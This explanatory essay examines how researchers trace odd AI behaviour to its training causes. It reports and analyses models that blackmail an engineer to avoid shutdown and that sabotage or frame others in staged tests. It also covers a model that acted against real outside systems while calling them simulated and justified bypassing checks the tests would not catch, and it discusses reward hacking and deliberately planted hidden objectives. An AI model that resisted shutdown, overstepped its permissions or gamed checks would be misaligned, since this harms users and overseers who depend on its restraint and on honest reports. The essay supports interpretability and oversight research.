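Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Searching the training data for a cause would have been difficult without some idea of what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got that idea from the model's internal activations.

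A natural language autoencoder consists of two more copies of the model under study. One copy receives the model's internal activity at a single token, a vector h, and writes a short text about it. The other copy reads only that text and tries to rebuild the vector, producing h′. Training makes

average of ‖h − h′‖²

as small as possible. The text therefore has to carry information about the activity, but nothing in the formula requires it to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

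In one conversation that ended in Russian, the texts referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The word "vodka" in the prompt was probably not the trigger, because the references began before it and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They found the same pattern in five conversations with five different languages. References to the eventual language appeared early and persisted, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

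The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that the fine-tuning data contained faulty pairs, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs that a user's first language was not English and reply in that language. The researchers then searched the data and found such pairs.

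Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states outright that this data caused the switching. That is probably right. The guess came before the search and described an odd and specific fault, so finding it is much better evidence than noticing a suspicious pattern afterwards. But the researchers don't report how many faulty pairs there were. They also don't report the result of training a model without those pairs, which is missing from the goblin case too.

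The autoencoder's texts alone would not have been enough, because they often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a passage were more reliable than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words, and altered the model's activity using the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited texts. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time, sometimes in rather broken verse.

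In a harder test, an AI auditor had to discover why a model behaved strangely in dozens of small ways, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had planted the cause by training the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with autoencoders but no access to the training data found this cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Autoencoders evidently help, but most attempts still failed, and the successful Russian case depended on being able to search the training data.

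### Blackmail in staged tests

The blackmail investigation began with a fictional scenario in which an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and also learns about the engineer's affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this:

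- the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding it;
- it was a side effect of other training, such as training for technical skills;
- safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now think that the third explanation is largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenario the model read emails and acted on its own. Pretraining data also includes a lot of science fiction in which machines resist being switched off. In 2023, Anthropic had applied influence functions to a model's answer about being shut down and identified similar texts as influences.

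One of their tests used a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research and changed only the name of the AI in the story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when that AI was not called Claude. This counts somewhat against the first explanation, because if safety training had rewarded such behaviour, the name most closely associated with that training should have made it worse. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, however, so the name was not the only factor.

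Most of the other evidence comes from attempts to fix the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning material | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
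| Similar material, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, expanded to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to match Claude's principles | 19% |

These results fit the third explanation less well than they first appear to. If Claude had only lacked examples of how to behave in such scenarios, thousands of examples should have helped a lot, yet they lowered the rate by only seven points. The advice worked far better, although it consisted of chats in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Claude seems to have lacked reasons it could apply to new situations more than it lacked familiar situations. Familiar situations may also matter, because adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises made the models improve slightly faster,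 even though no exercise required a tool.

The researchers also tried to change the habits from pretraining more directly, by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

### From a cure to a cause

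Stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail whether it came from science fiction or from a faulty reward. The fall from 65% to 19% is therefore evidence that such stories can influence the behaviour, but only weak evidence that a lack of them caused it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because it includes models trained without the suspected material. Its models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of other data. With ordinary data, the model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test questions. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding artificial documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

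Removing text about AI reduced such choices by 14 percentage points, so that text evidently contributes to them. Adding good examples reduced them by 36 points. Someone who had run only the second experiment might have blamed bad stories about AI for most of the problem, but more than two thirds of it remained after those stories were filtered out. The effect of a remedy can therefore greatly overstate how much a suspected cause contributed. These results come from different models and questions, so we can't apply the percentages to Claude.

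Kutasov and colleagues have a separate argument against the first two explanations. They gave four versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning and found that the behaviour of each kept improving. They reason that it should have worsened if reinforcement learning had been teaching blackmail. But they used only exercises designed to make the model less harmful. Without any training for technical skills, the test can't show whether that kind of training was to blame, so it does little to weaken the second explanation.

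In simple cases, Anthropic trains a model with and without a suspected exercise and compares the results. The blackmail study reports no such comparison for the original Claude 4 training. Its conclusion is a reasonable best guess, and Kutasov and colleagues hedge it, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Anthropic's public statements were firmer. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", but the experiments don't establish that such text was the main cause.

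Training that suppresses a measured behaviour without addressing its cause can make the problem harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

### Biased reasoning in Mythos 5

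During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real outside systems while its written reasoning described those systems as simulated. In July, Anthropic suggested that the model did this because it believed the systems were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own account.

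Researchers used counterfactual tests on inputs to check whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its actions. They restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. The stated belief was therefore at best a partial cause of the actions. Anthropic describes the pattern as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

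The same kind of test gave a clearer result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had acted against a real company's system in a similar evaluation. Evidence that the company was real barely reduced how often the model interacted with the system, from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Finding out how training had produced biased reasoning was much harder. Anthropic first checked whether reinforcement learning had rewarded it. An AI classifier searched training episodes for milder forms, in which a model recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. In Mythos 5, the most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check something, at 42.1% of flagged episodes. Only 0.5% involved the claim that a situation wasn't real.

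| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Anthropic concludes from the flat or falling rates that its training did not directly encourage the behaviour. But the overall rate could also stay level if training rewarded biased reasoning in some exercises and discouraged it in others. A comparison like OpenAI's for creature words would be more informative, because it would show whether rollouts with biased reasoning received higher rewards than those without it on the same task. Anthropic does not report having made this comparison.

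The mild forms may also be largely unrelated to the serious ones. Anthropic measured severity separately, by running each model 60 times in simulated scenarios and having another model grade its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Opus 5 about 1.7, even though Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild cases at the end of training among the five models in the table.

A more specific suspicion was that training exercises on imitation websites might have taught Mythos 5 to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, and to treat that assumption as permission to act badly. Some of these exercises were faulty and had no legitimate solution, and models occasionally took reckless or dishonest steps in them because they correctly reasoned that nothing was real. On certain tasks of this kind, Mythos 5 justified bad actions this way in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14%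 late in training. But Opus 5's late rate was 0.21%, and it showed much less biased reasoning afterwards, so these exercises alone don't explain the difference between the two models.

Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. In a simulation of a different security incident, that version carried out the harmful plan in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Reward hacking can evidently produce behaviour of this general kind, but the simulation does not show whether it did so in Mythos 5.

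### Two versions from the same checkpoint

The best experiment in the September investigation compared two models that started from the same copy of Mythos 5, saved midway through reinforcement learning. One became the final Mythos 5. The other trained with more alignment exercises, some of which made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting that it had failed.

| Model | Mean severity of biased reasoning | Median |
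|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| With more alignment exercises | 2.8 | 2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Severity fell by 2.4 points in the branch with the extra exercises and by 1.1 points in the branch without them. Because the two branches had the same history until they split, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between models from different generations. The extra exercises very probably reduced biased reasoning.

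The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Each branch is a single training run, and runs can differ considerably by chance. When Anthropic originally chose between two candidates for Mythos 5, the one it released also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Anthropic does not state whether the branch in this comparison had them too. If it did not, those rewards could account for part of the 1.3-point difference.

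The comparison also can't show where the biased reasoning came from, because the shared starting point already had the highest score of the three. The biased reasoning arose earlier, in pretraining or in the first half of reinforcement learning. The missing exercises are a cause of the final model's behaviour only in the sense that more of this reasoning survived without them.

Anthropic had left the exercises out because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because its employees found the version without them more usable. Alignment tests at the time showed a slight deterioration, but it was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. It says it could not identify a single root cause.

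### What outsiders can check

Anyone can count mentions of goblins in a model's answers, and researchers can test a proposed mechanism on open models, as Zhao and colleagues did. Checking that a particular reward scored creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets requires the reward, the rollouts and the datasets, and checking the two versions of Mythos 5 requires their shared checkpoint. Public documentation cannot replace this access. For example, in the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

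The developers also decide which behaviours to investigate and which results to publish, so successful traces are probably overrepresented, and simple causes make better stories than complicated ones. A company may also prefer to blame the internet rather than its own rewards. But OpenAI blamed its own reward for the goblins, and Anthropic published an investigation in which it found no single cause and criticised its own decision. These two candid reports are still not a representative sample of unexpected behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents across several companies by May 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

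METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these investigations would include running the models and analysing their training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the Mythos 5 incident and three others, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic describes the access as wide-ranging and mentions transcripts and confidential interviews with employees, but not training data or the ability to retrain a model. Transcripts and interviews could considerably improve the account of what happened, but they are less likely to reveal which part of training was responsible.

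Even broad access doesn't guarantee that other people can check the result. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covered the pace of the company's research and, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes, was separate from the investigation of the incidents. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The same objection would apply to detailed training records, which an outsider would need to trace a behaviour to a reward.
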